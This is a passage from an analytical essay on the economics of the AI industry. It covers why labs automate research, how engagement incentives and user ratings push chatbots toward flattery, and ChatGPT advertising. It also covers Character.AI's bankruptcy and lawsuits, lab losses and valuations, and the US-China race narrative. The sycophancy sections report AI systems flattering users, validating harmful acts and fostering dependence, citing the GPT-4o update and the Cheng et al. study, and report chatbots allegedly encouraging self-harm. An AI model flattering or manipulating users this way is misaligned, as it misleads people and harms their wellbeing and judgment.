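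Saving wages is a less convincing motive for the labs than for a bank or an airline, because the labs' largest expense is compute. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on research staff. Automating half of the staff's work would save at most $500 million. If the same automation sped up research enough to get 20 per cent more out of the compute, the gain would be worth $2 billion. Any added advantage over rivals may matter more than either sum, because leads are short.

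A lab that mainly wanted to save wages would use automation to do the same research with fewer people. Anthropic instead reports far more code per engineer, which suggests that it took most of the gain as extra output. Counting code overstates the gain, since a model can write ten lines where one would do, but Anthropic still appears to have chosen to expand output.

A better labour-process argument than the one about wages is that automating research would free labs from depending on top researchers, who are scarce and can take what they know to a rival. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and the board reinstated him within days. Taylor wanted managers to stop depending on employees with that much power. Reducing that dependence is a plausible reason to automate research, but no lab has given it as one.

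Pasquinelli includes speed among the drivers of automation, alongside profit, space, energy and the cost of labour, so labour-process theory can accommodate what the labs are doing. It is less able to explain why speed should matter more in a lab than in an airline. The race games explain this by the reward for arriving ahead of a rival. In Gan's model, the takeoff period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering. A lab that reaches this point first can use its lead to get further ahead, so the prospect of automated research is itself a reason to hurry.

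Every research experiment that Claude runs also uses compute that Anthropic could sell to a customer. A company that only wanted to cut wages would automate research until the next dollar of compute saved less than a dollar of salary. Labs would go further if they also valued the time they gained. One could check whether they go further by comparing what they spend on compute for research agents with what the same work would cost in salaries, but they have not published those figures.

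## Products designed to hold users' attention

Most weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing, and few want it to replace an employee. OpenAI can earn money from them only by persuading them to subscribe later or by selling something else, such as advertising. Critics of the technology industry have studied advertising businesses for years, and many expect chatbot makers to repeat what search engines and social networks did.

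### From searches to predictions

Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism is the best-known account of that business. A search engine needs some data about its users to work well, such as which link people click after a given search. But it can also record where people are, what time it is and what they looked for last week. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff calls the data beyond what the service needs "behavioural surplus". Google's software uses this surplus to predict what people will do, and Google sells the predictions to advertisers, which lets its executives claim that it doesn't sell personal data. Zuboff thinks advertisers were only the first customers, since anyone who gains from predicting or influencing behaviour could buy predictions too.

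People tell chatbots things that a search engine would have to infer. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, holds private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of its business or assets. They had a simpler version of Zuboff's worry, that records people create while using a service become an asset somebody else can buy. They did not accuse the company of selling predictions.

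Zuboff's theory is mainly about prediction, whereas the usual complaint about chatbots is that companies design them to keep people talking. The two are connected because longer use yields more data and more room for advertisements. But Zuboff does not count data that a company uses to improve its own service as surplus, and a lab that trains its next model on users' ratings is improving its service, at least if the users are better off for it.

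### How a rating becomes flattery

Chatbot companies want high usage because advertisers pay to reach users and investors see user growth as a sign of success. They therefore have a reason to prefer whichever version of a model people like best. If users' ratings supply some of the rewards in reinforcement learning, and users like being told they are right, training makes the model more agreeable. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

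OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case in detail. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

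Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

The episode supports part of the critics' mechanism. OpenAI used users' ratings in training and looked at usage patterns, among other measures, before a launch, though it does not list return visits as a training signal. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting users to become dependent. But ChatGPT carried no advertisements in 2025, so longer conversations were costing OpenAI money. The quick withdrawal also suggests that obvious flattery can hurt a company.

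### What people prefer, and what keeps them talking

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from American, Chinese and French developers. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on which people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the author's side in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest acts in another set of questions. Overall, they affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. (This is apparently a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the forum posts was zero.)

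Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to come back with similar questions.

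These return figures are based on what people said after one exchange, not what they did later. The experiments also had no neutral version, so some participants may have preferred approval to criticism but might have liked a balanced answer just as much.

In a longer trial that measured actual use, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of topic. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The increase of about 11 per cent from the neutral to the engaging voice is fairly direct evidence that design affects how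 long people talk.

The people who used the chatbot most ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But Fang and colleagues assigned each person a chatbot design, not an amount of use, so some people may have talked more because they were becoming lonelier for other reasons. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

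Two other results complicate the idea that warmth creates dependence. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent on it than those who typed. And people told to discuss personal matters spent less time on it than people who could choose any subject.

### When longer conversations pay

Every reply uses compute, so a chatbot company does not automatically gain from longer use. Suppose each reply costs the company half a cent. A free user sees one advertisement for every five replies, and each advertisement earns 4 cents. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much they use the chatbot, and a business customer pays 1 cent a reply. The table shows what the company makes from each type of user in a month.

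| Customer | 300 replies | 900 replies | Effect of the longer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user, no advertisements | −$1.50 | −$4.50 | −$3.00 |
| Free user, with advertisements | $0.90 | $2.70 | +$1.80 |
| Subscriber | $18.50 | $15.50 | −$3.00 |
| Business paying by use | $1.50 | $4.50 | +$3.00 |

Advertising turns a free user's extra conversation from a cost into a gain only if the average reply earns more from advertisements than it costs to produce. In the example, the average reply earns 0.8 cents, so if it cost 1 cent to produce, longer use would increase the company's losses.

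A subscription company would most like customers who rarely write, but it also needs them not to cancel. Suppose 10 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for ten months and brings in a total margin of $185. A more flattering model raises use to 400 replies a month, which lowers the monthly margin from $18.50 to $18, but only 8 per cent cancel. The average subscriber then stays for 12.5 months and brings in $225. Flattery can therefore be profitable under a subscription because it keeps people subscribed, even though the extra replies cost the company money. This would explain the GPT-4o update better than a wish to increase the time people spend using the product.

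Business customers who pay by use also bring in more revenue when they use more, but an employer can compare the bill for a coding agent with the work it finishes, and will object to paying for conversation that doesn't help with the work.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, a month after promising not to optimise the product for time spent. By the end of August the advertisements were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). The number of advertisers rose from about 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). Annualised revenue was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run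 Rate*, 2026), though the last figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

That is fast growth from a small base. Even $3 billion a year from advertising would be less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026. Spread across more than 1 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is less than 17 cents a month each, which would pay for about 33 replies at the example's cost of half a cent. That average includes subscribers and others who never see an advertisement, so an extra reply to a user who sees advertisements may well cover its cost. But on these figures, advertising is probably not yet a strong reason for OpenAI to lengthen conversations.

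Results for advertisers were also uncertain. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that the advertisements were not performing. OpenAI's pitch to advertisers is that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. This resembles search advertising, in which one question from someone about to buy a boiler is worth more to advertisers than an hour of personal conversation. A company that sells advertisements this way gains more from predicting purchases than from holding attention, which is closer to Zuboff's theory than to the usual complaint about social media.

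### Companions, lawsuits and new laws

Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests that holding users' attention is not enough to make money. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones such as ChatGPT, according to research cited by Fang and colleagues. Character.AI was worth $1 billion in 2023 but filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it described its user base as "large and engaged" and its field as costly to develop. It also blamed lawsuits and regulators. But according to the filings described in Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. Koebler treats the bankruptcy as an early sign of an AI bubble bursting, but it is better evidence about companion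 chatbots, whose long conversations use a lot of compute and bring in little money.

Families have sued Character.AI over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers who used it, and the company had settled some of these claims by June 2026. That month, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged people to starve themselves. The company has since added safeguards, and Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour.

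In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made false claims about safety. But the states also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulates people to raise engagement and make them dependent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one argument made in eight courts. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October.

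New York and California passed child-safety laws for AI in the same month, according to Mills's *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), calling for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies in place of voluntary commitments. One practical reason, given by the attorneys general in the Character.AI case, is that a buyer of the company could reverse the limits it chose to place on minors' use.

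Liability makes engagement less profitable, but it doesn't affect every firm equally. Mills reports that in August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Meta can pay that from its advertising profits, but a smaller company could not survive it.

### Race models and models of attention

The race games described earlier leave out the product that people use, so flattering users would gain their players nothing.

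Economists who study advertising include the product in their models. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a chatbot company that decides whether to include advertisements in each reply. The user engages with the reply or goes elsewhere, depending on how attractive each option is. Only replies with advertisements earn money immediately, but replies without them keep more users, who may later subscribe.

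Suppose the reply is worth 2 to the user without an advertisement and 1 with one, and the alternative is worth 1. The model gives the chance of engagement as *e*^*v* / (*e*^*v* + *e*^*w*), where *v* is the value of the reply and *w* is the value of the alternative. The chance is 73 per cent without the advertisement and 50 per cent with it. If the advertisement earns the company 2 cents from each engaged user, it brings in 1 cent per user on average. In a simple version where only engaged users come back, the company earns more without the advertisement if each returning user brings in more than about 4.3 cents later.

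If a rival improves until the alternative is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 2.3 cents, so competition gives the company more reason to leave out the advertisement. This is consistent with the finding in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) that intrusive advertisements annoy people and reduce their engagement. But competition also rewards anything that makes a reply more attractive, and the formula does not distinguish useful answers from flattering ones. Many users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments could not tell them apart.

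This gives the commercial account an advantage in explaining race behaviour 4. In most of the games, a lab with no rivals would have no reason to race. It would still have a reason to make its chatbot pleasant, because people could stop using it, and rivalry adds to that pressure. The behaviour may slow the race a little, since the compute used to answer free users is not available for research.

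### Firms the account fits poorly

The account is weakest for companies that sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from businesses and has not announced any advertising. Its incentive is to get customers to hand more work to its agents, which has more to do with automation than attention. The cloud companies also earn little from longer chats, although Google and Meta could combine chatbots with their existing advertising businesses.

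However, Claude was one of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and seven of the 11 were open-weight models, which earn their developers nothing when people run them on their own computers. Flattery therefore does not depend on advertising. Cheng and colleagues blame training models to satisfy users immediately, which companies with very different customers all do. How a company earns money may matter more for how hard it tries to remove the flattery afterwards.

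Researchers could check this by putting Cheng and colleagues' questions to OpenAI models released before and after February 2026, and to Anthropic models from the same months. If advertising makes models more flattering, OpenAI's should have become more flattering relative to Anthropic's.

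## Why investors fund a race that loses money

Character.AI's losses ended in bankruptcy, but investors still finance OpenAI, which loses billions of dollars every quarter. If the pursuit of profit drives the race, it is odd that one of the leaders is so far from making a profit.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). But OpenAI's revenue is growing faster than its loss. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

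Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to its amended filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, based on figures from Sacra, an investment research site.

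Nvidia, meanwhile, makes more profit in a quarter than both labs take in, on the figures Xinhua reported in November.

| Company | Latest quarterly revenue | Result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | −$1.09 |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | −$0.03 |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | Net income of $65.3 billion | +$0.56 |

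The comparison is rough because these are different measures of profit. The two labs also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

The hyperscalers, which sit between the labs and Nvidia, expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and are borrowing a growing share of the money. There are at least five explanations for why investors accept the losses, and more than one could be true.

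### Profitable models, unprofitable companies

Dario Amodei gave the best-known answer in August 2025 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In his example, a lab spends $100 million on a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, while spending $1 billion on the next model. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on its successor.

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on training the next | Company's result |
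|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Both finished models earned twice what they cost, but the company's loss grows every year. The company would make a profit if training costs stopped growing so fast. If the 2026 model also cost $10 billion, and the 2025 model earned twice its cost like the others, the company would make a $10 billion profit in 2026.

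Amodei accepted that models might stop improving, leaving the lab with one large expense and no return on it. In the example, the two successful models made a combined $1.1 billion, and a $10 billion failure would lose about nine times that amount.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in an interview with Amodei in February 2026. He suggested that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months, then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model. If so, the cost of the next model is part of the cost of earning money from the current one.

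Amodei replied that the industry will have only three or four firms, because entry is so expensive, and that a few firms don't compete their margins down to nothing. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium. Suppose buyers take no units of a product at $100 and one more unit for each dollar the price falls below that, and each unit costs $10 to supply. If three firms each choose how much to sell, the price settles at $32.50, whereas with 30 firms it settles at about $12.90. But each of the three firms earns about $506 before paying for training, so all three would lose money if rivalry pushed every training budget to $600.

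He also argued that a lab's profit depends on how well it predicts demand, because it has to reserve compute long before it knows what customers will buy. Suppose a lab pays $100 billion for compute and expects to use half of it to serve customers, who would pay $150 billion. If demand is as expected, the lab makes $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, it loses $25 billion and has three quarters of its compute left for research. On this view, a loss can mean that the lab overestimated demand, and the research it does with the surplus compute may make it a stronger competitor.

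The most careful test so far is *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The study estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and running the models cost about $4 billion, which left about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn that back at the same rate, but OpenAI replaced it after four.

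That calculation depends on which research is counted as GPT-5's. Sevilla and colleagues point out that some of it will also help later models, which would make GPT-5 look better. Including salaries and marketing, which they left out, would make it look worse.

Amodei's account fits Anthropic better, although the company's revenue was outgrowing its costs. In his example both grow tenfold from 2024 to 2025, so the loss does too. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent about $9.7 billion, $4.1 billion of it on training, according to Epoch AI. A year later its quarterly revenue was 12 times as high, while its compute bill for the first nine months was a little over four times as high. But *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, which supports Patel's point that it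 cannot stop training new ones.

This answer would be wrong if several generations of models each earned less than they cost, or if a lab held its training budget steady for a few years and still lost money. By a rough estimate, GPT-5 earned less than it cost.

### Fictitious capital

A company's owners can get rich while the company loses money if its share price rises. Marx called shares and bonds fictitious capital because they are claims on future income rather than machines or materials. Their price is the yearly income divided by the rate of interest. At 5 per cent interest, a claim on $50 a year is worth $1,000. Without any increase in production, its price rises to $1,250 if the interest rate falls to 4 per cent, or to $2,000 if the rate stays at 5 per cent and buyers come to expect $100 a year.

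Expected growth matters even more. If buyers expect the $50 to grow by 3 per cent a year for ever, they divide it by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate, which makes the claim worth $2,500. At 4 per cent growth it is worth $5,000, so raising the growth forecast by one percentage point doubles the price, even though nobody can check the forecast.

Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, a 10 per cent annual return would require the company to earn $150 billion a year forever, or about $242 billion a year if the earnings began six years from now. Its adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $2.6 billion, or roughly $10 billion a year. In June, PitchBook calculated that even the earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the latest annual rate.

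Most of Anthropic's reported $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from the rising value of its shares. Revaluing notes that convert into shares, and similar instruments, accounted for $21.9 billion of it. When the shares rise in value, Anthropic owes the holders something worth more and records the increase as a loss, while the holders gain about the same amount.

Scott Timcke of the University of Johannesburg relies heavily on the concept of fictitious capital in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (July 2026). One of his examples is OpenAI's 2025 valuation of $300 billion, 25 times its annual revenue of $12 billion. The company was recently seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and had annualised revenue of about $50 billion, so the multiple was again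 25. The valuation had risen no faster than sales, but it was still far ahead of profit. A 10 per cent return on $1.25 trillion is $125 billion a year, two and a half times OpenAI's revenue.

Rising share prices explain why shareholders tolerate a lab's losses better than they explain why the lab incurs them, since shareholders would prefer the same growth for less money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans no dividends, so for now its shareholders can get money out only by selling. Shareholders in a lab cannot all sell at once, because each needs a buyer who expects the price to hold.

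This explanation would be wrong if investors kept funding losses for years after giving up hope of a higher price. OpenAI's autumn fundraising supports it, since investors offered less money when they doubted the valuation.

### Profit in chips and data centres

Some of the money labs lose goes to their suppliers, so investors who sell them chips or cloud services can earn back part of their stake. Nvidia's quarterly profit was about six times OpenAI's loss. Someone who owned shares in the whole industry might therefore be doing well.

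Chipmakers record their profits long before anyone knows whether the chips will pay for themselves. Suppose a chipmaker spends $44 making chips, sells them to a cloud company for $100, and immediately reports a $56 profit. The cloud company spreads its cost over five years, at $20 a year. In the first year, the two companies together report a profit of $36, even if no customer has used the chips. If no customer ever does, their combined loss after five years will be $44, the cost of making the chips.

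Nvidia's profits show that hyperscalers are willing to invest, but not that the investment will pay off. To recover $500 billion spent on AI equipment that lasts five years, with a 10 per cent return, the hyperscalers would need about $132 billion a year on top of the cost of electricity and staff. If they spent $500 billion every year, they would need about $660 billion a year by the fifth year. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year at their latest rates. The gap is still large, but it is smaller than these figures suggest because the hyperscalers have other AI customers and use some of the equipment for their own products, and because buildings last much longer than chips.

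This answer works best for investors who sell to the labs. At Anthropic's listing, suppliers invested much less than other buyers, many of whom sell the company nothing. Some of those buyers may also own Nvidia shares, but they could have bought those without buying Anthropic's. The answer would fail for suppliers too if they kept financing labs after their margins on chips and cloud services disappeared.

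### Paying to protect another business

A loss on AI can work like an insurance premium for a company that already has a profitable business. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year and thinks it has a one in ten chance of losing half of that unless it keeps up in AI. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, which is worth $50 billion today at an interest rate of 10 per cent. The company could lose up to $50 billion on AI to remove that risk and be no worse off. If the chance were three in ten, it could lose up to $150 billion.

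This adds a probability to Crotty's account of coerced investment. It fits Alphabet, because chatbots could replace its search advertising. It fits Amazon less well, because AI brings customers to Amazon's cloud whichever lab is ahead, so expected sales explain its spending more simply.

The labs now have something to protect, which they did not when they started. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not develop AI that improves AI. In the February interview, Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if its competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the company might go bankrupt first.

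If companies spend on AI to defend their existing businesses, those with the most income at risk should spend the most, and they should spend less when rivals cut back. Defense could not be the main reason if hyperscalers with little to lose from chatbots spent as much as those with a lot to lose, or if one company kept building after the others had stopped.

### The rate of profit

The Marxist explanation is that investors accept poor returns from AI because returns are poor across the economy and they have to invest their money somewhere.

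Timcke combines three accounts of how this happened. The first is Marx's theory of a falling rate of profit. In the second, the historian Robert Brenner finds persistent overcapacity and declining profitability in manufacturing since the 1970s. In the third, the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi argues that Dutch, British and American dominance each began with an expansion of production and trade, then shifted to an expansion of finance as good opportunities in production ran out. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Britain lent and invested abroad while Germany and America overtook its industry. In the United States, finance's share of corporate profits rose from 10 to 40 per cent between 1980 and 2006. Timcke sees the AI boom as a continuation of this shift towards finance, even though it also involves building data centres across the country.

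Marx defined the rate of profit as *s*/(*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *c* is spending on machinery and materials and *v* is spending on wages. He called the ratio of *c* to *v* the organic composition of capital.

| Machinery and materials (*c*) | Wages (*v*) | Surplus value (*s*) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | $20 | 20% |
| $90 | $10 | $10 | 10% |
| $90 | $10 | $20 | 20% |
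| $99 | $1 | $1 | 1% |
| $99 | $1 | $4 | 4% |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

Employers can offset mechanisation by getting more surplus from each dollar of wages, as in the third row. But the surplus cannot exceed the value that workers add, and fewer workers add less. On this theory, AI that could do every job would reduce the profit rate to zero, however much the economy produced, because there is no surplus value without workers.

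Timcke applies the argument to the labs themselves, noting that they spend far more on compute than on staff. This step is weaker, because Marx thought that competition spreads surplus value between industries in proportion to their capital, not their workforce. Suppose one industry has $90 of machinery and $10 of wages, another has $70 and $30, and each makes a dollar of surplus for each dollar of wages. The total surplus is $40 on capital of $200. If investors can move their money freely, each industry ends up with $20, although workers in the first produced only $10. A lab with few workers can therefore be very profitable by Marx's reasoning, and the falling rate of profit should appear in the economy's average, not particularly in OpenAI's accounts.

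### Critics of the law

Many economists, including some Marxists, reject the law. One objection is that better methods also make machines cheaper, so a factory may use twice as much machinery per worker without spending more on it.

A more formal objection came from the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio, who proved in 1961 that the average rate of profit cannot fall if firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices and real wages stay the same. For example, farmers in an economy that produces only corn might use 80 tonnes as seed and pay 20 in wages to grow 120, a profit of 20 per cent. They would switch to a new method only if it needed less than 100 tonnes in total for the same harvest, such as 92 of seed and 6 of wages. The ratio of seed to wages would rise from 4 to about 15, but the profit would also rise, to 22 on 98, or 22 per cent. A fully automated method that needed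 95 tonnes of seed would earn 26 per cent, whereas Marx's formula gives a rate of zero when there are no workers.

The two results differ because Okishio measured profit in goods and Marx measured it in labour. Investors are paid in money, which buys corn whether a robot or a farmhand grew it. But Okishio's result depends on wages staying the same, so profits could still fall if workers won higher pay.

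Andrew Kliman, who defends the law, replies that the theorem values machinery at today's prices, whereas an owner's return depends on what the owner paid for it. If better methods keep making equipment cheaper, owners keep taking losses on equipment they have already bought. This fits AI quite well, since a data centre full of last year's chips loses value when better chips arrive. But the argument is about how quickly owners write off old equipment, and firms can allow for that in the prices they charge.

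Timcke cites Michael Roberts, who found falling rates of profit across the G20 economies since 1950, and Esteban Maito, who found a downward trend in 14 countries since the nineteenth century, with partial recoveries. A falling rate is consistent with Marx's explanation but does not establish it. Brenner blames competition between manufacturers who would not leave overcrowded industries, which is closer to Crotty's account than to one based on the organic composition of capital.

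### Surplus capital and the demand for compute

The claim that capital lacks outlets does not depend on the law, because overaccumulation can have other causes. The evidence for the claim from the AI industry is mixed.

Timcke expects overproduction in AI to mean more computing capacity and trained models than anyone can use profitably. In the autumn of 2026, however, compute was scarce. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. In a glut, short-term prices would be below contract prices. A glut could still follow when the data centres now under construction open, since shortages often lead many companies to build at once.

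Fundraising by the leading labs is also hard to reconcile with a surplus of capital. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion in December, only weeks after Anthropic had sold more than $80 billion of shares. Investors were choosing between the two labs, whereas capital with nowhere else to go should have made it easy for a leading lab to raise money.

Much of Timcke's case for weak profits also rests on figures from 2025, when Anthropic had annual revenue of $5 billion and was losing money. Timcke mentions that this revenue had grown to $47 billion by mid-2026 but still concludes that the sector's course is unsustainable. Timcke is careful in places, calling the evidence on the organic composition of capital consistent with the theory but not proof of it.

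Several years of good profits across the industry, without large write-offs, would count against this answer, because Timcke expects substantial destruction of capital in every scenario. Evidence that investors put large sums into AI while other industries offered high returns would also count against it. But Timcke's prediction has no date, so a defender can always say the crisis is still to come.

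### Is it a bubble?

A boom is a bubble if future income will not justify today's prices, and AI revenue has so far beaten most forecasts. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

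In October OpenAI gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Landymore (2026) says in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that this fed talk of a bubble. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Even with the lower figure, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $118 billion by the end of September, well above the forecast for December.

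Growth has slowed since then. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent in the third quarter, after 144 per cent in the second. Some of the slowdown came from lower prices, which cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple a lab's revenue in a year, so OpenAI's slowdown is more worrying if it lasts.

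The labs have committed to buying compute on the assumption that growth will continue. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its purchase commitments total $895.4 billion. If the payments were spread evenly over five years, it would owe about $179 billion a year, more than twice its current revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that the company will pay easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is near saturation.

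Optimists often cite Uber, which lost money for 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. Sevilla and colleagues put its accumulated deficit at $32.5 billion. OpenAI's adjusted losses in the second and third quarters of 2026 came to $21 billion, almost two thirds of Uber's deficit. The dot-com crash is a better guide to what could go wrong. Timcke observes that many internet pioneers failed even though they were right about the importance of the technology. AI could likewise transform the economy while investors in the first data centres lose their money.

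### Could anything refute all five?

A critic who holds all five explanations can explain almost any financial result. If a lab makes a profit, its models are paying for themselves. If it loses money, its shareholders are waiting for a higher price, its suppliers are collecting the profit, a richer company is protecting itself, or investors have no better use for their capital. Used this way, the explanations cannot be proved wrong, and they do little to explain why the race is as fast as it is.

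These explanations make different predictions about who would stop paying first if AI share prices crashed, so a crash would be better evidence for choosing between them than the boom has been. Investors who had hoped to sell at a profit would leave early. Suppliers would keep lending to labs as long as the labs' orders covered the cost of the support, and a company protecting its search business would keep spending as long as its rivals did. If surplus capital were the cause, the money would leave AI and start a boom somewhere else, unless the crash had destroyed too much of it.

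All five also assume that AI's funders expect to make money or avoid losing it. Large, lasting funding from people with neither motive would refute all five. OpenAI's first donors come closest to being such funders, since they gave $137 million to a nonprofit that promised them no return. In March 2026, OpenAI raised almost 900 times as much from investors who wanted a return.

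## How firms use the contest between nations

AI companies need some things that governments control and investors cannot provide, such as building permits, connections to the electricity grid and light regulation. In the United States, companies often argue that they need these to beat China. Some scholars think the race between nations is largely a story that companies tell to get what they want from governments. Others think the race is real and is the reason the companies compete.

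### One argument for many requests

The rival in Sam Altman's 2015 email was Google. By 2017, Altman was telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace, according to a New Yorker report cited in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Transformer article draws on a 2026 paper by its author, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others.

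Companies have since used China to argue for very different things.

| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | No strict limits on facial recognition | America would "fall behind Chinese competitors" |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | No safety-testing law in California | The law would "let China take the lead on AI" |
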